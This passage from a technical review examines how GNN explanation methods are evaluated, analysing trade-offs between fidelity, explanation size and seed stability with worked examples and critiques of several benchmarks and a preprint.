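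Kosan and colleagues also compared counterfactual explanations of the same molecule. RCExplainer changed the prediction by deleting one edge, and CF² did so by deleting three, which removed the whole nitro group. RCExplainer's explanation was better by size, but the chemists they consulted clearly preferred CF²'s.

This is an informal observation about one molecule, and the paper does not give the number of chemists. It is still a useful counterexample, because the explanation's intended users preferred the one that was three times as large. Many of the smallest edits also make little chemical sense. Deleting a single bond outside a ring splits a molecule in two. On Mutagenicity, only 70 of RCExplainer's edited graphs were connected, compared with about 233 expected from the original data.

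However, the chemists' preference doesn't show which explanation was more accurate. Removing a nitro group matches what chemists already believe about mutagenicity. If the GNN had relied on a single bond, the smaller explanation would describe the model better, and its strangeness might be the most important thing to tell the user.

*Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* tries to measure familiarity directly. The user supplies a library of known motifs, such as chemical groups, and a neural network called NeuroMatch converts each motif $q$ and the explanation $S$ into lists of numbers, $z_q$ and $z_S$. It learns to do this so that, if the motif is part of the explanation, none of its numbers exceeds the corresponding number for the explanation. The interpretability score is

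$$
\text{interp}(S) = \sum_q \frac{C(q)}{1+\lVert \max(0,\, z_q - z_S)\rVert^2}.
$$

The fraction equals $C(q)$ if the motif fits completely, and half that if one of the motif's numbers is too high by 1. The weight $C(q)$ is positive if the motif is more common in the predicted class than in the other, and negative if it is less common.

The same explanation can get different scores from users with different libraries, which is reasonable because a chemist and a bank clerk recognise different things. But a motif's weight depends on how well it separates the classes, not on how familiar it is. A carbon ring equally common in mutagenic and harmless molecules has a weight of zero, although every chemist would recognise it. An explanation could also score highly by including the expected groups along with many irrelevant edges, because the formula doesn't penalise extra edges. The method limits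 size separately, through a fixed budget.

Its results on BA-2Motif show how a small budget can make an explanation less recognisable. With budgets of 6 and 8 edges, the interpretability scores were at or near zero because the explanations didn't have room for a whole planted shape. A fragment of a familiar motif may be harder to identify than the whole motif.

If a GNN has learned an unexpected shortcut, a search that rewards familiar groups is less likely to reveal it. Asking chemists which explanations they prefer carries the same risk. The preprint's search also rewards fidelity, which should reduce this risk, but users choose how much weight each criterion gets.

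### When the right answer is large

Some predictions depend on many edges. One task in B-XAIC, the benchmark of real molecules with rule-based labels, concerns the number of rings. If a GNN correctly counts four separate six-membered rings, a complete explanation needs 24 bonds, but an explanation limited to ten edges can't fully cover even two of the rings.

For the same benchmark's boron-free molecules, the correct mask has equal scores. Equal scores produce the highest possible entropy, so the correct mask gets the worst value for conciseness.

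Zitnik Lab tested how explainers cope with larger answers by generating two kinds of graph, one with triangles as the planted motif and one with houses. It measured unfaithfulness as

$$
1 - e^{-\text{KL}},
$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the GNN's output on the selected part is from its output on the original neighbourhood. Zero is a perfect score, and values near 1 are very poor. Averaged over eight explainers, unfaithfulness was 0.75 for houses and about 60% lower for triangles, or roughly 0.30. Zitnik Lab concludes that current explainers fail on graphs with large ground-truth explanations.

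The cutoff may account for part of this gap. A triangle has three edges and a house has six. In a neighbourhood of 20 edges, keeping the top 25% leaves five, which is enough for a triangle but not for a house. Even an explainer with a perfect ranking would have to leave out part of the house. Letting every explainer keep as many edges as the true explanation contains would distinguish errors caused by bad rankings from errors caused by a cutoff that keeps too few edges.

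A preference for small explanations looks harmless on a benchmark that contains only small motifs. On real data without ground truth, users cannot tell whether a three-edge explanation is complete or includes only three of the 24 edges it should contain.

Size comparisons can also favour explainers that were designed to produce small explanations. GNNExplainer's loss includes a size penalty, and Kosan and colleagues list a size constraint for all five of the explainers in their overview of factual methods. Plain gradient methods have no such constraint. If GNNExplainer's mask has a lower entropy than a gradient mask, the penalty may be the only reason. Increasing the penalty usually shrinks the masks for the same GNN without making the model easier to understand.

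## How do stability and size trade off against fidelity?

An explainer that always reports the whole graph has perfect sufficiency and perfect seed stability, but it explains nothing. One that always reports an empty graph is equally stable and as concise as possible, but it leaves out everything the model used. Useful explanations lie between these extremes, where improving one criterion sometimes worsens another.

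Suppose a graph has 30 edges, including two separate motifs of six edges each. The GNN gives the positive label if it finds at least one complete motif, and the negative label otherwise. The table compares six ways of explaining a positive prediction. (Two empty reports count as identical.)

| Reported edges | Size | Keeps the label on its own | Removal changes the label | Expected Jaccard similarity between seeds |
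|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No | No | 1 |
| One edge from each motif, at random | 2 | No | Yes | 0.12 |
| One motif, at random | 6 | Yes | No | 0.5 |
| Always the first motif | 6 | Yes | No | 1 |
| Both motifs | 12 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| The whole graph | 30 | Yes | Yes | 1 |

If the explainer picks one of the two motifs at random, two runs agree completely half the time and share nothing the other half, so the expected similarity is 0.5. Always picking the first motif raises the similarity to 1 without changing size or fidelity. But removing that motif does not change the prediction, because the second motif still supports the label, and the explanation never shows the reader that the second motif exists. An explanation with both motifs is stable, sufficient and necessary, but twice as large.

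The two-edge explanation is the smallest one whose removal changes the label, because removing it breaks both motifs. It is also the least stable, since there are 36 such pairs to choose from.

All these conflicts come from redundancy. If the graph contained only one motif, an explanation consisting of its six edges would be sufficient, necessary and perfectly stable. The severity of the trade-off therefore depends on the model and the graph as well as on the explainer.

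### Larger explanations and fidelity

In GraphFramEx, Amara and colleagues argue that there is no good size for an explanation. A small one omits important elements and so is not sufficient, while a large one includes irrelevant elements and so is not necessary. The claim about large explanations holds for necessity in the ordinary sense but not for the usual measure, because removing more edges usually changes the output more. Kosan and colleagues found that necessity was low but increased as they removed more of the graph. An explainer can therefore improve its necessity score by adding edges to its explanation, even irrelevant ones.

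Sufficiency can fall as an explanation grows, even though the whole graph is always sufficient. Kosan and colleagues found this when they plotted sufficiency against the number of edges, for example with PGExplainer on MUTAG. They explain that the effect of an added edge depends on the edges already present. A bond from nitrogen to oxygen may support "mutagenic" only if the bond from the ring to the nitrogen is also present. An explainer that gives each edge one fixed score can misjudge such combinations and add an edge that lowers the model's output. Small fragments unlike the training data may also cause some of the dips.

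The preprint *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection*, which scores explanations by familiar motifs, reports fidelity at four budgets. Its fidelity score is a version of the characterization score, which is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity.

| Dataset | Explainer | 6 edges | 8 edges | 10 edges | 12 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | GNNExplainer | 0.218 | 0.256 | 0.285 | 0.322 |
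| MUTAG | PGExplainer | 0.234 | 0.256 | 0.278 | 0.331 |
| BA-2Motif | GNNExplainer | 0.079 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.131 |
| BA-2Motif | PGExplainer | 0.178 | 0.240 | 0.280 | 0.312 |

Doubling the number of edges allowed in an explanation raised GNNExplainer's fidelity on MUTAG by almost half, but the larger explanations may not have captured the model's reasoning any better. If the sufficiency component was 0.9 at both sizes, an increase in necessity from about 0.11 to 0.19 would explain the whole gain, and necessity tends to rise simply because more edges are removed. On BA-2Motif, GNNExplainer reached only 0.131 with 12 edges, so allowing more edges does not compensate for ranking them poorly. According to the preprint, the highest-scoring edges of a mask may be disconnected, which lowers the scores of both explainers.

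By contrast, SubgraphX's score on BA-2Motif fell from about 0.8 with a budget of 6 to about 0.6 with a budget of 12. The preprint attributes this drop to SubgraphX's top-down search, which can stop before removing irrelevant outer edges when the budget is larger. The preprint's own method builds an explanation up from nothing and may use less than the full budget.

On a sample of 20 BA-2Motif graphs, that method's fidelity jumped from about 0.50 with a budget of 8 to 0.92 with a budget of 10. The preprint attributes this jump to whether the planted shape fits within the budget. But a planted house has only six edges, so it should fit at every budget tested. The software may count each edge twice, once in each direction, as PyTorch Geometric stores it. A budget of 10 would then hold five edges, and the budgets in the table would not be comparable with those in other papers.

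### Larger explanations and stability

A larger budget raises the overlap that two runs would have by chance, but it can also make room for padding. Which effect is stronger depends on the size. Suppose a 30-edge graph contains one motif of six edges, and an explainer always finds it and fills any remaining places at random. The approximate agreement between two runs is then:

| Budget | Jaccard similarity | Corrected for chance |
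|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 12 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| 30 | 1.00 | undefined |

The Jaccard similarity falls as padding edges are added to the explanation, then rises again as the explanation grows to cover most of the graph. After correction for chance, it only falls. An evaluator who sees only the value at 20 edges might conclude that the explainer is unreliable, even though it identifies the motif every time. Measuring stability at several explanation sizes would show where the reproducible part ends.

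The budget tables in *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* also include a stability score, which rises with the budget for every method. It doesn't measure seed stability, however. The method makes slightly altered copies $G_1, \dots, G_N$ of the graph $G_0$, finds an explanation $S_i$ for each, and calculates

$$
\text{stab}(S) = \sum_{i=0}^{N} R(S_i, G_i)\,\text{sim}(S, S_i),
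$$

where $R$ is the weighted sum of fidelity and interpretability that the method already optimises. This is a measure of perturbation robustness with the other two criteria built into it. An explanation gets a high score by resembling other explanations that have high fidelity or contain familiar motifs.

Some of the rise in scores with budget may come from the formula alone. One of the two similarity functions sums a value over every pair of nodes, with one node taken from each explanation. If doubling the edges roughly doubles the nodes, there are about four times as many pairs to sum. When the budget doubled from 6 to 12 on MUTAG, this score rose by a factor of 4.4 for GNNExplainer and 4.1 for PGExplainer. The other function averages over matched nodes, which avoids this problem, but the scores still include fidelity, which rises with the budget. Larger explanations may capture features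 that are less sensitive to perturbation, as the preprint suggests, but these scores cannot establish that.

### Stable explainers and faithful explainers

For explanations that preserve the label, Kosan and colleagues recommend either RCExplainer or GNNExplainer. These two methods are near opposite ends of the paper's comparison of stability across seeds, so sufficiency and seed stability do not trade off at a fixed rate. On IMDB-B, RCExplainer had the highest agreement between seeds, but Kosan and colleagues describe its sufficiency there as subpar. They argue that GNNExplainer does well on sufficiency because it optimises a new mask for each graph with a loss that directly rewards sufficiency.

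Gradient methods provide clearer evidence that an explainer can be both faithful and reproducible. Input×Gradient, which multiplies each input by its gradient, is deterministic. In the node classification benchmark by Nerini and colleagues, it scored 0.94 on pertinence for features and 0.86 for edges, compared with 0.90 and 0.54 for GNNExplainer. Gradient methods did badly in GInX-Eval, but these results provide no evidence that an explainer must give up fidelity to become reproducible.

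Stability and fidelity can conflict when the explanation also has to be small, as it does under GNNExplainer's size penalty. Suppose the GNN in the two-motif example gives the positive label a probability of 0.97 when both motifs are present and 0.95 when only one is. Keeping both motifs lowers the prediction error by 0.021 but adds six edges to the explanation. PyTorch Geometric's penalty of 0.005 per edge adds 0.030 to the loss for those edges, so the loss is lowest with a single motif. Either motif gives this minimum, and the seed determines which one the explainer finds. The penalty of 0.001 in Dive into Graphs adds only 0.006, so the loss is lowest with both motifs. The explanation is then larger, but the runs no longer have this reason to differ.

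This calculation assumes idealised masks of zeros and ones. One could test it by varying only the penalty and recording size, fidelity and seed stability together.

Kosan and colleagues suspect that a size penalty also affected CF². They adjusted this explainer to search only for edges whose removal changes the label, and expected it to find them more often. On the synthetic dataset Tree-Grid, it failed for 99% of nodes, compared with 9% for the explainer CF-GNNExplainer. They suggest that the adjustment had little effect because the size penalty dominates CF²'s objective. But CF²'s few successful edits there removed seven edges on average, compared with 1.4 for CF-GNNExplainer. A dominant size penalty should produce small edits, so the explanation is doubtful without an experiment that changes the penalty.

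Averaging masks over several seeds is another possible remedy, but it doesn't always improve stability, as the two-motif example shows. Suppose an explainer picks one motif at random in each of five runs, and the software averages the five masks. With a budget of six edges, the explanation contains whichever motif was picked more often. Repeating the whole procedure gives the same motif only half the time, so the expected similarity is still 0.5, despite five times the computation. With a budget of 12, the averaged mask contains both motifs unless all five runs picked the same one, which has a probability of 6%.

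Keeping only edges that recur in most runs removes random padding, but it can also remove valid evidence. If a graph contains two motifs, either of which is sufficient to explain the prediction, and each run finds one of them at random, each motif will appear in about half the runs. A rule that keeps only edges found in at least 90% of runs would then return nothing, even though every run found a sufficient explanation.

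### Two scores from one deletion sequence

Nerini and colleagues report no significant trade-off between pertinence and Effective Compactness (the number of deletions needed to change the prediction). Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients did well on both in most tasks. For node classification, the rankings of the eight explainers by average pertinence and by average compactness agree closely, with a rank correlation of about 0.99 for features and 0.93 for edges.

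The two scores agree partly because both come from the same sequence of deletions. An order that lowers the output quickly will tend to change the label early and stay below the random orders until then, so it does well on both.

Pertinence does add some information beyond the number of deletions, though. For edges in node classification, GNNExplainer and the decomposition method LRP needed almost the same number of deletions (42.8 and 43.1), but their pertinence was 0.54 and 0.75.

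A more important limitation is that neither score depends on how many edges the user sees. Nerini and colleagues ranked all the relevant edges and did not vary the size of the reported explanation. They found that rankings which change the prediction quickly also beat random rankings, but they did not test whether an explanation cut to three edges is less faithful than one cut to ten.

### Equal sizes and Pareto fronts

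Explainers return explanations of different sizes by default, so Amara and colleagues equalize the sizes before comparing fidelity. They considered keeping a fixed share of the edges, all edges above a threshold score, or the top $k$ edges. They chose the top $k$ because it limits the number of edges for any graph or explainer.

Comparing explanations of equal size removes the advantage of reporting more, but the winner may depend on the size chosen. On BA-2Motif, SubgraphX had higher fidelity than the method proposed in *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* at size budgets of 6 and 8, and lower fidelity at 10 and 12. All four differences exceeded three times the combined standard deviation between seeds, though that standard deviation is a rough estimate from 20 graphs and at most five seeds.

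A fixed budget can also penalise an explainer for finding more evidence. Suppose an explainer gives all 12 edges of the two motifs the same score, but the budget is 10 edges, so the software drops two at random. In 55% of cases it drops one from each motif, which leaves neither complete, and the explanation is no longer sufficient. If an explainer finds only one motif, its explanation stays sufficient under the same budget.

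Another approach is to compare methods on several criteria without combining them. A method is on the Pareto front if every method that beats it on one criterion does worse on another. The table illustrates this with results from Kosan and colleagues for explainers that try to change the label. It gives the share of graphs on which each explainer failed and the average number of edges it edited when it succeeded. Lower is better for both.

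| Explainer | AIDS: failures | AIDS: edges edited | MUTAG: failures | MUTAG: edges edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCExplainer | 0.91 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 1.1 |
| CF² | 0.98 | 5.3 | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| CLEAR | 0.84 | 165 | 0.55 | 17 |

On AIDS, RCExplainer is better than CF² on both criteria, so CF² is not on the Pareto front. CLEAR is on the front because it has the fewest failures, even though an edit of 165 edges to a small molecule is useless as an explanation. On MUTAG, CF² fails on 90% of the graphs but is still on the front because its edits are 0.1 edges smaller than RCExplainer's, a difference well within the published spread.

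A place on the front is therefore a weak recommendation, because it can rest on a negligible difference and each added criterion gives a poor method another way to qualify. When Nerini and colleagues plotted pertinence against computing time, Saliency and LRP joined the front because they are fast. Nerini and colleagues left stability out of their plots because it varied so little between explainers. Including it would not have changed the front for their node classification results, since the methods with the best pertinence and compactness also have a stability of 1. Including stability could matter a great deal in the benchmark by Kosan and colleagues, where explainers differed much more in seed stability.

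### Weights chosen by the user

A Pareto front still leaves users to choose a method. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* instead lets them weight fidelity, interpretability and stability, and searches for the explanation with the highest weighted sum. The preprint fixes the budget at 10 edges and varies the weights, so the resulting surface shows how fidelity trades off against familiar motifs, but not how much fidelity a smaller explanation would lose.

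The main variable is $\rho$, the fidelity weight divided by the sum of the fidelity and interpretability weights. On MUTAG, increasing $\rho$ up to about 0.27 raised fidelity while interpretability stayed constant. Between 0.27 and 0.64, fidelity rose as interpretability fell. Above 0.64, fidelity no longer improved, but interpretability kept falling. A user has to choose between fidelity and interpretability only in the middle range, since outside it one can improve without worsening the other.

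On BA-2Motif, fidelity and interpretability rose and fell together. Its motif library contains exactly the two planted shapes that determine the label, so the most familiar subgraph is also the most faithful one. The MUTAG library has about twenty chemical motifs, which match the classifier's rule only partly. The two criteria therefore conflict only when a user's expectations about the model are wrong.

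The stability weight made little difference on MUTAG. A linear model using only $\rho$ accounted for 68% to 95% of the variance in the three scores, and adding the stability weight increased this by at most six percentage points. According to the preprint, this is because stability and fidelity are strongly correlated on this dataset. But the stability score includes fidelity, so some correlation is guaranteed. The result is therefore not evidence that robust explanations are usually faithful, and it does not concern agreement between seeds.

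Weights can also be misleading because the criteria have different scales. The preprint's default weight for fidelity is ten times its weight for interpretability. Even after rescaling, fidelity contributed 24 to 32 times as much as interpretability to the total on MUTAG, depending on which of the preprint's figures one uses, and about 61 times as much on BA-2Motif. It is therefore unsurprising that removing the interpretability term changed fidelity on MUTAG by less than 0.01.

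The preprint acknowledges another limitation, which applies to any weighted sum. Suppose there are three possible explanations, scored from 0 to 1 on fidelity and conciseness. $A$ scores 0.9 and 0.1, $B$ scores 0.45 on both, and $C$ scores 0.1 and 0.9. All three are on the Pareto front. With a weight $w$ on fidelity and $1-w$ on conciseness, the totals are

$$
A = 0.1 + 0.8w, \qquad B = 0.45, \qquad C = 0.9 - 0.8w.
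$$

The larger of $A$ and $C$ is always at least 0.5, so no choice of weights selects $B$. A user who wants a balanced explanation would get an extreme one at every setting and might conclude that no compromise exists.

The preprint mentions two methods that avoid this problem. The Chebyshev method selects the explanation whose largest weighted shortfall from the best available score is smallest. With equal weights it selects $B$, whose shortfalls are both 0.45, while $A$ and $C$ each have one of 0.8. The $\varepsilon$-constraint method sets a minimum for all criteria but one and optimises the remaining one. Requiring a conciseness of at least 0.4 and then maximising fidelity also selects $B$.

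### Limits in place of weights

Kosan and colleagues take a label-preserving explanation to be the smallest subgraph for which the GNN predicts the same label as for the whole graph. Under this definition, fidelity is a requirement and the explainer minimises size. The number of edges therefore depends on the model's behaviour, whereas the evaluator chooses a fixed budget.

Zorro's objective comes from rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory that studies how much of a signal one must keep to stay within a permitted error. Applied to explanations, the general idea is

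$$
\min_S |S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(S) \le D_{\max},
$$

where $D(S)$ measures how much the model's output changes when only the selected part $S$ is preserved. As *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* describes it, Zorro uses such an objective to cover validity, sparsity and perturbation robustness together, and solves it by greedy search. The preprint's objection is that Zorro fixes the relative importance of these properties in advance, so the user cannot adjust it. It also did not test Zorro, whose fidelity measure concerns node features, on its own tasks, where the label depends on structure.

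A single objective avoids disputes about weights, but it doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. In the two-motif graph, the smallest subset that preserves the prediction is one motif. The preprint describes Zorro as deterministic by construction, and a deterministic search would return the same motif every time. The explanation would score perfectly on sufficiency and seed stability while omitting the other motif.

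If an explanation must be necessary as well as sufficient, the smallest one is a complete motif plus a single edge of the other, seven edges in all. These edges preserve the label on their own, and removing them breaks both motifs. There are 12 such explanations, and two chosen at random have an expected Jaccard similarity of only 0.48. The characterization score would rate all of them as highly as the 12-edge explanation containing both motifs, but a reader would probably mistake the single edge for an error, and would learn less than from seeing both motifs in full.

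### Leaving size out of the evaluation

Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, drop sparsity from the evaluation. They argue that it favours conciseness over faithfulness and can reward explanations that omit critical features. The ten measures in their framework, AIM, cover accuracy against known answers, explanations of single predictions, and explanations of a whole model. For single predictions, AIM measures sufficiency, necessity, robustness to changes in nodes and edges, and consistency, which is the overlap between the nodes that two runs report. They developed AIM partly for GNNs with interpretable components, and all the models of this kind they tested had low consistency, especially on real data.

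AIM's consistency measure is similar to stability across random seeds, but its scope is unclear. The formula compares two explanations of the same graph by the same explainer, while the accompanying text also mentions variation between models.

An explanation's size still depends on the threshold applied to the node scores. Proszewska and Siddharth try nine thresholds and select the one with the best accuracy or, if there is no known answer, the one with the highest sum of sufficiency and necessity. This is better than an arbitrary budget because it uses the model's behaviour to determine the size. But neither sufficiency nor necessity penalises irrelevant nodes. In the two-motif example, an explanation with both motifs and several unrelated nodes would score as well as one with only the two motifs.

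AIM's version of necessity is also a weak test in this example. The evaluator removes the explanation and keeps each of the other nodes with a probability of one half. If each motif has five nodes, a motif outside the explanation survives intact only 3% of the time. Removing one motif would change the label in 97% of samples, even though the other motif makes it redundant. Removing a few irrelevant nodes would change the label in 94% of samples, because the random deletions usually break both motifs. The sufficiency scores would still differ clearly, at 1 for the motif and about 0.06 for the irrelevant nodes.

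Proszewska and Siddharth tested their choice of threshold by raising and lowering it by 0.1, and report no statistically significant differences. Some of their published averages do not fit this. With the higher threshold, their own model's accuracy fell from 0.503 to 0.379 on BA-2motifs and from 0.309 to 0.199 on another synthetic dataset. A t-test on either drop, using their standard deviations for ten splits, gives a p-value below 0.01. Some decline is expected, because they had chosen the original threshold to maximise accuracy. But explanation size evidently still affects the results, even though their framework does not score it.

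### Which thresholds carry over to new data

Nerini and colleagues set a separate minimum standard for each criterion. They recommend a stability of at least 0.8, a pertinence of at least 0.6 and a runtime of less than five seconds per explanation. For Effective Compactness, the limit is 10% of features for node-level tasks and 25% for edge-level tasks.

Separate standards prevent a very good score on one criterion from hiding a failure on another. For example, GNNExplainer's feature explanations of node classifications pass easily, but its edge explanations fail on pertinence. However, a threshold can separate methods with similar scores and give the same result to methods with very different ones. For features, Guided Backpropagation passes with an average pertinence of 0.61 and Deconvolution fails with 0.58, although both averages have a standard deviation of 0.25. Input×Gradient also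 passes, with 0.94.

Nerini and colleagues expect the standards for stability and computing time to carry over reliably to new data, once computing time is adjusted for hardware and graph size. They advise users to retest pertinence and Effective Compactness on their own data, because both depend on the features, the graph and the model. They recommend 50 to 100 predictions for a first assessment and at least 200 before deployment. If computation is limited, the sample should include both confident and uncertain predictions.

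The advice on stability is sound for deterministic explainers, which score 1 on any dataset. Randomised explainers may give different explanations on repeated runs, and a benchmark cannot establish how much those explanations will differ on other datasets. For example, GNNExplainer's stability across seeds varied widely between the datasets that Kosan and colleagues used, even after correction for chance. Anyone using a randomised explainer should measure its stability on their own graphs, at the explanation size that users will see.
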